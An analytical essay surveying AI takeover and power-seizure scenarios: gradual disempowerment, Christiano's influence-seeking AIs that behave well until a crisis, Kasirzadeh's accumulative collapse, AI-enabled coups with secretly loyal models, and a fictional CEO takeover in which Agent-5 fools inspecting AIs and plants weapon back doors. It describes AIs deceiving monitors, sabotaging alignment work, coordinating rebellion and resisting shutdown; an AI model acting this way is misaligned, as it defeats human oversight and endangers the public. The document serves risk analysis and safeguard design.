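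Davidson accepts that ownership would be very unequal and expects economic power to become concentrated in a few people. Kulveit replies that both shares and taxes depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the tax, so people would rely on the state more as their other sources of influence disappear. Davidson asks why the state would matter more than it already does. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf explains that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

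This exchange matters more for a two-stage scenario than either side says. If most people lived on dividends and government payments, whoever captured the state could cut off nearly everyone's income at once. Even if people still owned most of the economy before a seizure, their ownership would give them little protection afterward. Davidson suggests giving everyone a stake in the stock market so that they wouldn't depend on the government to redistribute money every year. This would help if a future parliament became less generous, but a dictator could confiscate the shares.

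Access to investment was another unresolved issue in the economic argument. According to the same reply, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they could miss much of the growth even with excellent AI advisers. Other participants pointed out that AIs would face the same restrictions. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would favour the few people allowed to invest, rather than the AIs, which would again concentrate economic power.

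### Would leaders lose power too?

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If they had truthful superintelligent assistants, they would know where the competition was heading and could agree to stop. He guesses that a world in which alignment is solved but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

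One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept bad terms, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough competitors took such deals, even a more patient leader would need to take one to keep up. He also doubts that leaders could easily agree to stop, since there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. He expects safe AI to perform noticeably worse than unsafe AI, so competitors might not use a solution to alignment even if they had one.

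It isn't clear who is right about the leaders, but this matters less here than for the paper's original claim. Davidson largely accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence as states stop needing their labour. That could leave a few dozen people with most of the world's power and fewer people able to restrain them. He points out that this could happen without a coup, since business leaders and officials need only let the market run its course. But one member of this group might then try to remove the others. If Davidson is right, it is less likely that nobody ends up in charge, but a very small group still could.

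He also doubts that mild misalignment would last. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks if AIs don't seek power but still don't quite represent human interests. But over several years, companies would set millions of AIs that think more than 100 times as fast as people to work on alignment. If those AIs were reasonably well aligned, they would probably solve the remaining problems. If they sabotaged the research, people would face the familiar danger of power-seeking AIs. Davidson gives this as a reason to worry less about the slow process. But it also means that the slow process might be unstable, ending either in well-aligned AI, which a few people could still misuse, or in AI that tries to take over.

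Davidson then tried to build the best case for the paper. In his version there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models. Companies do better if they use AIs that divert some resources to the AIs' own goals, and people adopt beliefs that justify this, saying that an AI's goals are as good as anyone's or that they don't care what happens in 20 years. Customers dislike hearing otherwise, so companies stop offering AIs that tell them the truth about it. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that spend more than 99% of what they control on their own goals. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely. Nobody seizes power in his version, so a gradual loss of human influence need not lead to a seizure of power.

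### Is handing over control a mistake?

Davidson also objects to the assumption that people should keep making the decisions. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could be better in every respect. Insisting on human control might then be like letting a ten-year-old make a country's most important decisions. He thinks not handing over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

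Kulveit's question about whom the AI serves applies here too, since an AI perfectly aligned with a president might be excellent for the president and terrible for everyone else. Duvenaud argues in the interview with Wiblin that giving every citizen a loyal AI wouldn't solve this, because competition would continue. He also argues that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AIs capable of organising an effective protest or a coup. The state would keep the most capable models for itself, so citizens' AIs would represent their interests faithfully but lose most of the important arguments.

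A country could also hand over decisions to AI while keeping the means to take them back. It could let AI write its budget and run its hospitals but keep human soldiers, engineers who can operate the grid without AI, and courts that can order a system to stop. This would cost money, and Davidson would probably regard some of the spending as waste once there was strong evidence that the AI was well aligned. But much of that evidence would come from AI systems and the companies that make them. Until people can check it independently, the extra soldiers and engineers are fairly cheap insurance against being wrong.

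## Slow damage that ends in sudden breakdown

A country that had automated its power stations, police and army could lose control of them without anyone plotting a takeover. In a war or a natural disaster, many of the systems might fail together. Two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe roughly follow this pattern, with damage building up for years before a shock causes a rapid collapse. Neither account ends with a clear winner, so a seizure of power would require a further step after the collapse.

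### From easy targets to systems that seek influence

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning is much better at reaching goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. Trial and error can discover what persuades someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would lead to the kind of society the voter wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, but it might also suppress complaints and hide its own failures. In Christiano's scenario, companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

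At first, people notice these problems and choose better measures or ban the worst tricks. As the economy becomes more complicated, that job also becomes too hard, so they hand it to AI systems that again pursue something measurable. Everyone may never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for a while. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

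Christiano's other ending, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence, which for him includes control of armies. Developers train AI by trying a huge number of variations and keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes has good reason to perform well, since people give successful systems more to do. Its scores therefore look the same as those of a system that is just trying to do the job. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because influence is useful for many goals. But developers improve their systems gradually, and might arrive at one that is roughly trying to do the right thing before any system is clever enough to fake it.

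The slow decline sets up the sudden failure mainly by leaving people unable to tell AI systems that seek influence from those that don't. Someone who no longer understands how a business or a government department works can judge its AI only by results. Christiano (2023) said in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the less people understand a field, the more they have to train AI on outcomes. People also come to rely on AI to catch AI that misbehaves, and the monitoring systems may seek influence too. A police force that already hides its failures to improve its figures is also unlikely to report early accidents that might have warned everyone.

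Some accidents would probably happen. *What failure looks like* describes an automated company that might run off with the money, and a law enforcement system that might start seizing resources to stop officials from shutting it down. Cutting back on AI would be expensive, so people might wait for a clear warning. But if they were good at stopping small failures, they might not see a medium-sized one before a failure they couldn't recover from.

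That failure would probably begin with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, which puts others in conditions unlike anything in their training, and frightened people make further mistakes. Influence-seeking systems had behaved well because that benefited them, but now they have more to gain from controlling whatever comes after the catastrophe. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. Any orders they give in response are ignored too.

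The slow stage could be quite short. Replying to readers, Christiano said that a takeover by robot armies might follow within about a year of people losing the ability to steer events. He wrote at length about the earlier period because he thought it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. He also thought people would more likely than not solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

### Why many AIs might turn at once

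One reader of *What failure looks like* objected that the most influential AIs would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The reader compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day: the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without any strong agreement among themselves. The first reader still thought coordination would be difficult for AIs that were each about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy for AIs that were each about as powerful as a country.

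In the 2023 talk, Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or a coup. While people are in control, an AI that rebels alone can expect other AIs to crush it, so it behaves. If it expects the others to rebel too, joining them makes sense. Both situations are stable, and a shock can move the AIs from one to the other. Suppose 100 AI systems hold important positions and a takeover needs 60 of them. If ten misbehaved, the rest would expect them to fail. But if a war left people so stretched that 15 would be enough, those ten would look close to winning, and others might rush to join.

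Such a breakdown requires many AIs to share a hidden flaw, as Carlsmith thinks they might. Punishing small acts of sabotage might not remove the flaw. An AI could learn not to sabotage anything, or to attempt only sabotage too big for anyone to correct. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of per cent.

AIs can also fail together without seeking power. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) concerns AI agents that share a limited resource. If each agent decides at random whether to use the resource, their choices mostly balance out, but if they all reason the same way from the same recent history, they tend to make the same choice and overload it.

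Even a weak tendency to choose alike makes a big difference. If N agents each use the resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 100 agents each use a shared resource half the time, average demand is 50. If their choices are independent, the standard deviation is 5, so demand above 65 is extremely rare. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 16.5, and demand above 65 becomes fairly common. An electricity grid that could easily cope with a hundred unrelated control programs might therefore fail with a hundred similar ones, even though none of them would gain from the blackout.

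### Small harms and a final trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*), Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require a power-seeking AI. On her accumulative hypothesis, existential risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which the existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

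Her analysis has four steps: an initial disturbance, its spread, its amplification, and a catastrophic transition. One of her examples, a trading error, can illustrate all four. A program mistakenly sells some shares, which is the disturbance. It spreads when other programs react to the sale. They amplify it by selling too, which pushes the price down and causes more selling. The transition comes when the market passes some threshold and stops working normally, after which correcting the original error no longer helps.

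Kasirzadeh then applies this to a whole society in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

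The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis, which can happen without a single powerful bank causing it. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves had fallen too far. Vredenburgh concludes that a serious AI accident is less likely to prompt a ban in time if the danger accumulates like this. She suggests stress-testing the whole system, as central banks now do, to see how well it would cope with a shock.

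*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies a sudden collapse caused by interacting AI systems as a decisive risk, even though the vulnerability builds up beforehand. Kasirzadeh would call much the same process accumulative. The difference is only in the labels, but it shows that a simple division between sudden and gradual works badly for a catastrophe that is both.

Financial crises end, and it is less clear why the collapse Kasirzadeh describes wouldn't. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction,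 irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and say that anyone predicting one of these must explain separately why recovery would fail. Christiano's explanation is that the AIs that survive the breakdown are too capable for people to get rid of.

### What would turn a breakdown into a seizure

A breakdown stops institutions from working and takes control away from people, but it needn't give that control to anyone else, as a seizure does. Kasirzadeh's story ends in wars and failing governments, with nobody in charge. Christiano's story leaves AIs in charge, but there may be many of them, and he doesn't say that one defeats the rest. A reader of Christiano's post imagined that AIs had taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AIs and robot army remained under human control.

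A single winner could emerge if one party came through the crisis with its resources intact. A company whose data centres had their own power supply could keep running through a blackout that stopped its competitors, then buy or occupy what they had lost. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase was strong enough to buy the failing bank Bear Stearns and later most of Washington Mutual. It came out of the crisis larger, though governments and other banks could still restrain it. Christiano describes part of this scenario, in which influence-seeking AIs survive and compete for control. In Kasirzadeh's story, states and armed groups use the chaos to attack each other, but she doesn't describe any of them winning.

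Emergency powers could have the same effect. People in a blackout would probably accept a government that took over private computers and suspended elections, or an AI that offered to run the grid. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, one reader suggested that people might voluntarily give AIs more power to deal with a catastrophe, and that AIs expecting this would have a reason to cause one. Neither Christiano's post nor Kasirzadeh's paper includes this step. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, governments become weaker during the crisis. That is also possible, because a president can't use emergency powers if officials and machines have stopped responding.

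A seizure would be easier still if the AIs that turned against people were copies of one model with the same goals, because they could coordinate and wouldn't need to fight over the results. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim this, since her scenario has many different AI systems failing in different ways. Christiano's 2023 talk comes closer, because his AIs share a flaw and signal to each other when to act. But an AI whose goal is high scores on its own computer has no obvious reason to share power with one whose goal is high scores on a different computer. They might cooperate to remove people and then compete with each other.

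A reader of the 2019 post proposed a more direct route to one winner. AIs might coordinate better than people by merging their goals, so some countries would let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage over others. That AI could eventually overpower everyone. Christiano replied that this was one of many ways the details might differ, and that it would make the risks he described worse without changing the broad outline. That is reasonable for his purposes, since people lose either way. But his account therefore supports the claim that slow damage can end in a sudden loss of human control much better than the claim that it ends with one ruler.

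A breakdown could also start a new multipolar period. After China's central government lost control in 1916, rival warlords fought for more than a decade before the Nationalists nominally reunited the country in 1928. AIs that divided the world after a breakdown might fight over it similarly, and one AI or group of AIs could seize control years after people had lost their influence over the outcome.

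### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička argues that people would resist a gradual disaster, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposed by a bloc of people who have lost work or independence to AI.

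These examples make resistance seem likely, but not necessarily effective. The machines spread anyway, and Jedlička admits that the direct impact of both revolts was often short-lived.

In criticizing Kasirzadeh, Jedlička also slightly overstates how passive people are in her paper. In it, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely, and riots make the crisis worse. Her diagram of the gradual path even allows for local recoveries. Christiano, whose post Jedlička doesn't discuss, also expects resistance to fail. He predicts popular movements for reform and thinks some countries may really slow AI down, but he expects the reforms to be badly aimed and those countries to fall behind economically and militarily.

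Jedlička also argues that upheaval may come before the technology people fear. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people believe that AI is about to exceed human abilities, they may change laws, attack companies or start a conflict while AI is still fairly limited. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. It could speed up AI development or stop it, so predicting superintelligence might help prevent it.

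Resistance that reversed the process would undermine both accounts. Voters might force companies to keep people in important jobs and remove systems that nobody understood. A cyberattack in 2040 might then cause a week of disruption but not a collapse. Jedlička expects countries to differ, and thinks the European Union's tradition of job protection and social security may help it absorb the loss of work better than the United States can. A breakdown might then spare some countries, which would make a permanent global collapse less likely. But if Christiano is right about the disadvantages of slowing down, those countries would be weaker than their automated neighbours and might be unable to stop one of them from seizing power later.

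A violent conflict over AI could make a seizure more likely. Christiano names war as one of the triggers, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. A government that had crushed a revolt with automated police would have fewer opponents left and good evidence that it could rule without public consent. Jedlička also doesn't rule out an AI takeover, and suggests in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social unrest and deliberately set it off.

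His critique therefore counts strongly against a gradual collapse but much less against a two-stage scenario, which may even become more plausible if the slow stage produces open conflict. He gives no probabilities and stresses that revolutions surprise even their participants. The timing of the conflict probably matters a great deal. Once armies and power stations no longer need human workers, a revolt might achieve little except to give an AI or a ruler the crisis it was waiting to exploit.

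## A small group that uses AI to seize power

Sixty troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. Armies rarely stand aside in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives these examples and argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, overthrow an established democracy.

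In "AI-Enabled Coups", a report Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but they don't estimate how many such people would want to seize power. They find it most plausible that someone would start out wanting much less, and one motive they mention is the belief that a catastrophe would follow if somebody else were in charge.

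### Doing without accomplices

If robots had replaced an army's soldiers, a president planning a coup would need to know only how the robots would respond, rather than which officers would obey him. Davidson and colleagues doubt that an army would buy robots built for a coup. They think it would more likely buy robots that obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A president with a better AI adviser than anyone else had could ask it whether the robots would obey him, or have it search for a legal argument that they would accept.

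The head of an AI company could instead give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but really work for someone else. If the company's own AIs were secretly loyal to its chief executive, they could build the same loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on in turn. If the army then bought one of these later systems, the chief executive would have AI supporters inside the army and would not need to recruit people there.

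By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Secretly doing the same to a major model would still have taken a lot of technical work. Detection methods will improve, but Davidson and colleagues worry mainly that the people checking a model will have weaker AI than the company that made it, or that the company will not let them see enough of the model and its training data.

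Even if the army used no autonomous weapons, a small group could gain a large advantage from sole access to the strongest AI. The report estimates that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, but even a million copies would be a far larger staff than any group plotting to seize power has had. The copies could design weapons and run automated factories to make them, so the group wouldn't need human engineers or workers, who might reveal the plan.

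AI systems could also help with a traditional coup. In one of the report's examples, most officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers are human and could refuse to take part, but each believes that resistance is pointless.

### How a race prepares the ground

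Armies would normally be cautious about weapons that need no human operator. But if a rival country were using AI to invent new weapons every few months, waiting would seem dangerous, and a warning about coups would sound speculative. Davidson and colleagues also expect military competition to lead to rushed deployment. They expect less scrutiny during a war, pandemic or political crisis, when a head of state might bring in AI under emergency powers.

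They also explain why a race might leave fewer competitors. The cost of training the best models keeps rising, and the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind. A government might then merge the remaining projects to pool their computing power or keep the technology from rival states. They concede that the trend could go the other way. Only four groups developed the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty have done so since, and followers may keep copying or stealing what the leaders build. They consider these reasons weaker than the reasons to expect fewer competitors, though that judgment depends on how much AI speeds up research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation.

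A race might also concentrate talent in a few companies, but Davidson and colleagues worry more about companies no longer needing talent. Once AI does the research, executives can replace the researchers. Those researchers would otherwise have access to the best models and might notice if someone misused them. Davidson and colleagues also note that leaders could cite national security to restrict access to a model, keep information from auditors or hold back competing companies. They say little about how racing produces that secrecy. *AI 2027* shows this more fully when OpenBrain's security rules drive out worried staff.

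A slower first stage could also contribute to a seizure of power. The report mentions that job losses and political polarisation could cause unrest that makes coups more likely, and that governments that depend on revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether their citizens prosper. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to enforce. The report covers these points briefly and is mostly about a few leaders and their AI systems, but the points connect its argument to the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

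A coup of this kind can happen without a race. According to the report, the danger is greatest if there is only one leading project, whether or not it ever had competitors. A race therefore adds most to the danger if it ends with one company far ahead, or with a government merging all the companies to win.

### A chief executive who takes over quietly

Kastner (2025) tells a fictional story of one such seizure of power in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The story uses the dates and the fictional company, OpenBrain, from *AI 2027*, but assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, while nobody can reliably check afterwards what its goals are. OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and its chief executive likes being in control.

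In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to realize how important AI is and push him aside. The story compares this to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. AI already does most of OpenBrain's research, so few people are watching it closely. In August the chief executive uses his authority to get around the company's monitoring, and his AI assistant secretly makes the next model, Agent-4, loyal to him. The race helps him because the company has neglected security for fear of slowing down, and because a recent discovery of Chinese spies gives him a cover story.

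The government then sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain and takes away his special access, but too late. Agent-4 talks other ambitious committee members out of grabbing power and passes its hidden loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. In early 2028, under Agent-5's influence, the committee persuades the government to combine all American AI computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rival chief executives distrust the head of OpenBrain and demand that their own AIs inspect Agent-5. The government agrees, but Agent-5 is capable enough to fool the inspecting AIs, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy.

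Later that year the Pentagon asks Agent-5 to design the AI for its autonomous weapons and doesn't notice the back doors Agent-5 builds in. Agent-5 also favours the chief executive on social media, and one of his allies wins the presidency. He could now stage a military coup, but to avoid needless turmoil he gradually fills the administration with loyalists and rules from behind the president, as Japan's shoguns ruled in the name of the emperor.

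The chief executive still needs a lot of human help. Employees give him access, a president shuts down his competitors, and officers install his AI. None of them knows what they are helping him do, so he doesn't have to win them over. The story depends more on their ignorance than on robots, which he never has to use.

The AI Futures Project describes his position after August 2027 as essentially winning. That date may be too early. Until the government merged the companies, a competitor with equally good AI might have exposed the hidden loyalty, and officials would have had another supplier. The merger removed both possibilities, so it seems more likely to be the point when others could no longer take back his power.

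### Would it work, and who would be in charge?

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree widely about how likely a chief executive is to use AI to become dictator, assuming that no AI takes over first. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and they think the chance is higher if small groups are included.

One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could multiply the CEO's odds of success by more than ten. A tenfold increase would, for example, raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to about one in a hundred. That is still worrying, but the objection seems fair for the last part of the story, where much of the CEO's success comes from better speeches and friendlier algorithms. It applies less to hidden flaws in weapons, and the reader agreed that a secretly loyal AI could cause trouble in many other ways.

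The story's two technical assumptions are also in tension, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. If nobody can inspect an AI's goals, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him. An AI that was only using him would behave like a loyal one until it no longer needed him. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that a coup carried out with a misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself. The human coup would then be one more step towards an AI takeover. This risk might deter someone who thought carefully about it, but it would probably do less to deter a man already convinced that only he could be trusted with the future.

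### Rivals, courts and staff

The rival executives in the story were right, but they were months behind and were known to dislike the head of OpenBrain. With AI as good as his, they might have found proof. The AI Futures Project accepts that it would be harder for a single group to act against the government and civil society if several teams stayed at a similar level. Competing companies would have the expertise to check each other's models, and the government could avoid depending on one supplier. A multipolar period can therefore protect people from a coup. Merging the companies to beat a foreign rival would remove that protection, even if it helped the country win.

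Having several suppliers may not prevent a coup, though. If five companies each supplied an army with a different kind of robot, but all the robots were built to obey the president, the variety wouldn't stop him from using them to seize power. Davidson and colleagues also point out that many defence contractors might use the same leading AI to design their products, because they couldn't compete without it. A hidden loyalty or security flaw in that AI could then spread to weapons from several apparently independent suppliers.

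Courts and legislatures work slowly. A big antitrust case can take years, and American law allows a monopoly as long as the company doesn't behave anti-competitively. A company that made years of progress in months could become too powerful before a case ended. Judges may also decline to step in. In one of the report's examples, they allow a popular president to replace civil servants with AI that puts his instructions first.

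Staff can quickly check a leader's abuse of power by refusing to carry out orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than comply. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry badly damaged Nixon. The report cites the episode as an example of officials refusing an instruction they thought was wrong. If an AI had simply obeyed the order, there would have been no resignations to provoke an outcry.

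Employees also need to know what their colleagues are doing. At OpenBrain, fear of spies has left different teams hardly talking to each other, so nobody can combine what the teams know. A company with thousands of honest employees could still miss a plot if each of them saw only a small part of its work.

### Safeguards, and when they would act

The earliest safeguards would apply while several developers are still competing. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to merge AI projects unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build in protection against a coup if they do. They also want developers to share powerful AI widely. They see little danger in making most political and strategic abilities public, since people plotting a coup gain less from an AI strategist if everyone else has one. Developers can't safely make the ability to design weapons or hack public, so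 they could share those abilities only with trusted groups. Where even that isn't possible, outsiders should be able to read the records of how people use the AI.

Other measures would act while a company is building its models. The report recommends that auditors look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code, and that security rules apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. AI systems that do research should refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. But honest researchers sometimes need to build models with secret loyalties to test whether auditors can detect them. The report suggests recording and reviewing this work, or requiring several people to approve it, with stricter rules for projects that use a lot of computing power. Kastner also wants companies to end unmonitored access to their strongest models. These are the measures that could have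 stopped OpenBrain's chief executive, and most would have had to be in place by August 2027.

Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They could also ban government AI from serving a party or a politician. This ban is the main protection against a head of state, who may not need to tamper with a model if he can openly ask for one that obeys him.

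The last safeguard would be for AIs to refuse illegal orders during the attempt itself. They would have to recognise such orders, perhaps in the middle of a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues consider having AIs follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but this would give the writers too much power. Having AIs defer completely to a committee could let the committee stage a coup. Even a supreme court doesn't have that much power today, because people wouldn't go along with sufficiently unreasonable rulings. If the AIs relied on their own reading of the text of the rules, someone might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't solve this problem, but they recommend a huge effort to test models on strange and controversial cases beforehand.

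A powerful leader could also remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. The report acknowledges this but argues that no one person could cancel some of them, such as oversight by a legislature, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. It adds that even powerful people should want protection if they don't know who would end up in power. This last argument is most persuasive while several companies and politicians have a chance of winning. Once one is clearly ahead, that company or politician has much less reason to accept limits, so the best time to agree on them is probably early in a race.

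The AI Futures Project thinks a government that was worried enough could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It also expects a takeover by a chief executive to be less likely if alignment proves so hard that governments have to organise a slowdown, because officials would then be monitoring activity inside the companies.

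### From one country to the world

A successful coup gives its leaders control of one country. To rule the world, they would also have to overpower every other state that could resist them, or grow until those states no longer mattered. Davidson and colleagues think this is possible if the coup happens in the country with the most advanced AI, which they took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later. The same coup in a country far behind the leaders would be terrible for its citizens but leave the rest of the world largely able to defend itself.

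In Kastner's story, the chief executive never conquers China, which has a weaker but still superintelligent AI. The two sides divide Earth and space into spheres of influence. According to the AI Futures Project, he would have to disable China's AI project and overcome its nuclear deterrent to take everything. He would probably need a much bigger lead over China to do that, and weapons or cyberattacks that China couldn't easily defend against. Controlling the White House gives him neither the lead nor the weapons, though it does give him a much larger army that could use such weapons.

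A coup at home could make it easier to dominate the world by a slower route, economic growth. To outgrow all the others, a country would have to keep its technology from spreading. A democracy might be bad at that, because many voters would dislike shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that a group that had seized power might succeed, because obedient AIs running the government and the economy could block sales abroad.

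A coup could also make it harder for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, it is more likely that the United States and its allies would outgrow authoritarian countries together, by extending their controls on chip exports. If the allies stopped trading with a new American dictator, he would face a larger economy than his own, unless AI had already greatly increased the American share. A comment on the article argues that even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else if no one attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. A coup would give other countries a good reason to attack and to impose an embargo.

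A small group might also seize power after a country has already won the AI race. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could force all others to stop their AI programmes, by threats if possible and by military action if not. They add that it isn't clear whether the winning country would remain stable internally. If a small group then took over its government, the group would gain power over the whole world without having to defeat another state. Citizens who supported the race because they trusted their own government might find that power in the hands of people they had no reason to trust.

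A dictatorship might last indefinitely even without dominating the world. Davidson and colleagues warn that rulers could use AI to preserve their goals far into the future. Other states could intervene while they still had the strength, but they might instead sign a treaty not to interfere and have AI enforce it permanently. The bargain with China at the end of Kastner's story could become something like this treaty, with one man ruling the American share and no foreign power willing to remove him.

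## What the AI race of 2025 and 2026 shows so far

AI companies have been racing each other in earnest since 2025, so some claims in these scenarios can be checked against events. The three most important are that one competitor can pull away from the rest, that competition weakens oversight, and that many AI systems can act together without permission. None of the events below was an attempt to take over a country or the world, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

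### Is anyone pulling away?

On public tests, no company has led for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of those changes, a company's new model passed its own earlier one. The website Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4 came out.

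The margins between the leading developers are also small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI 1,481, with xAI and Google in between. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a 22-point gap means Anthropic's model would win about 53% of the votes against OpenAI's. The Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win about 39% against Anthropic. In late November the newsletter article *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, and put their annualised revenue at $81 billion and about $70 billion respectively.

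Followers are only a little further behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Open models may be falling further behind, though. On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

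All of this describes models that companies have released. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells its newest model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and goes mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. The strongest hacking abilities are therefore less widely available than general ability, which matters if an attacker needs to be ahead in only one area. But enough organisations have access that Anthropic isn't keeping those abilities to itself.

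The larger gap may be between the models companies sell and the best models they have. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen unnamed sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If both companies have such models, neither is necessarily ahead of the other. But competitors can't copy a model they can't use, so withholding one for safety could help a company get far ahead without public scores showing it.

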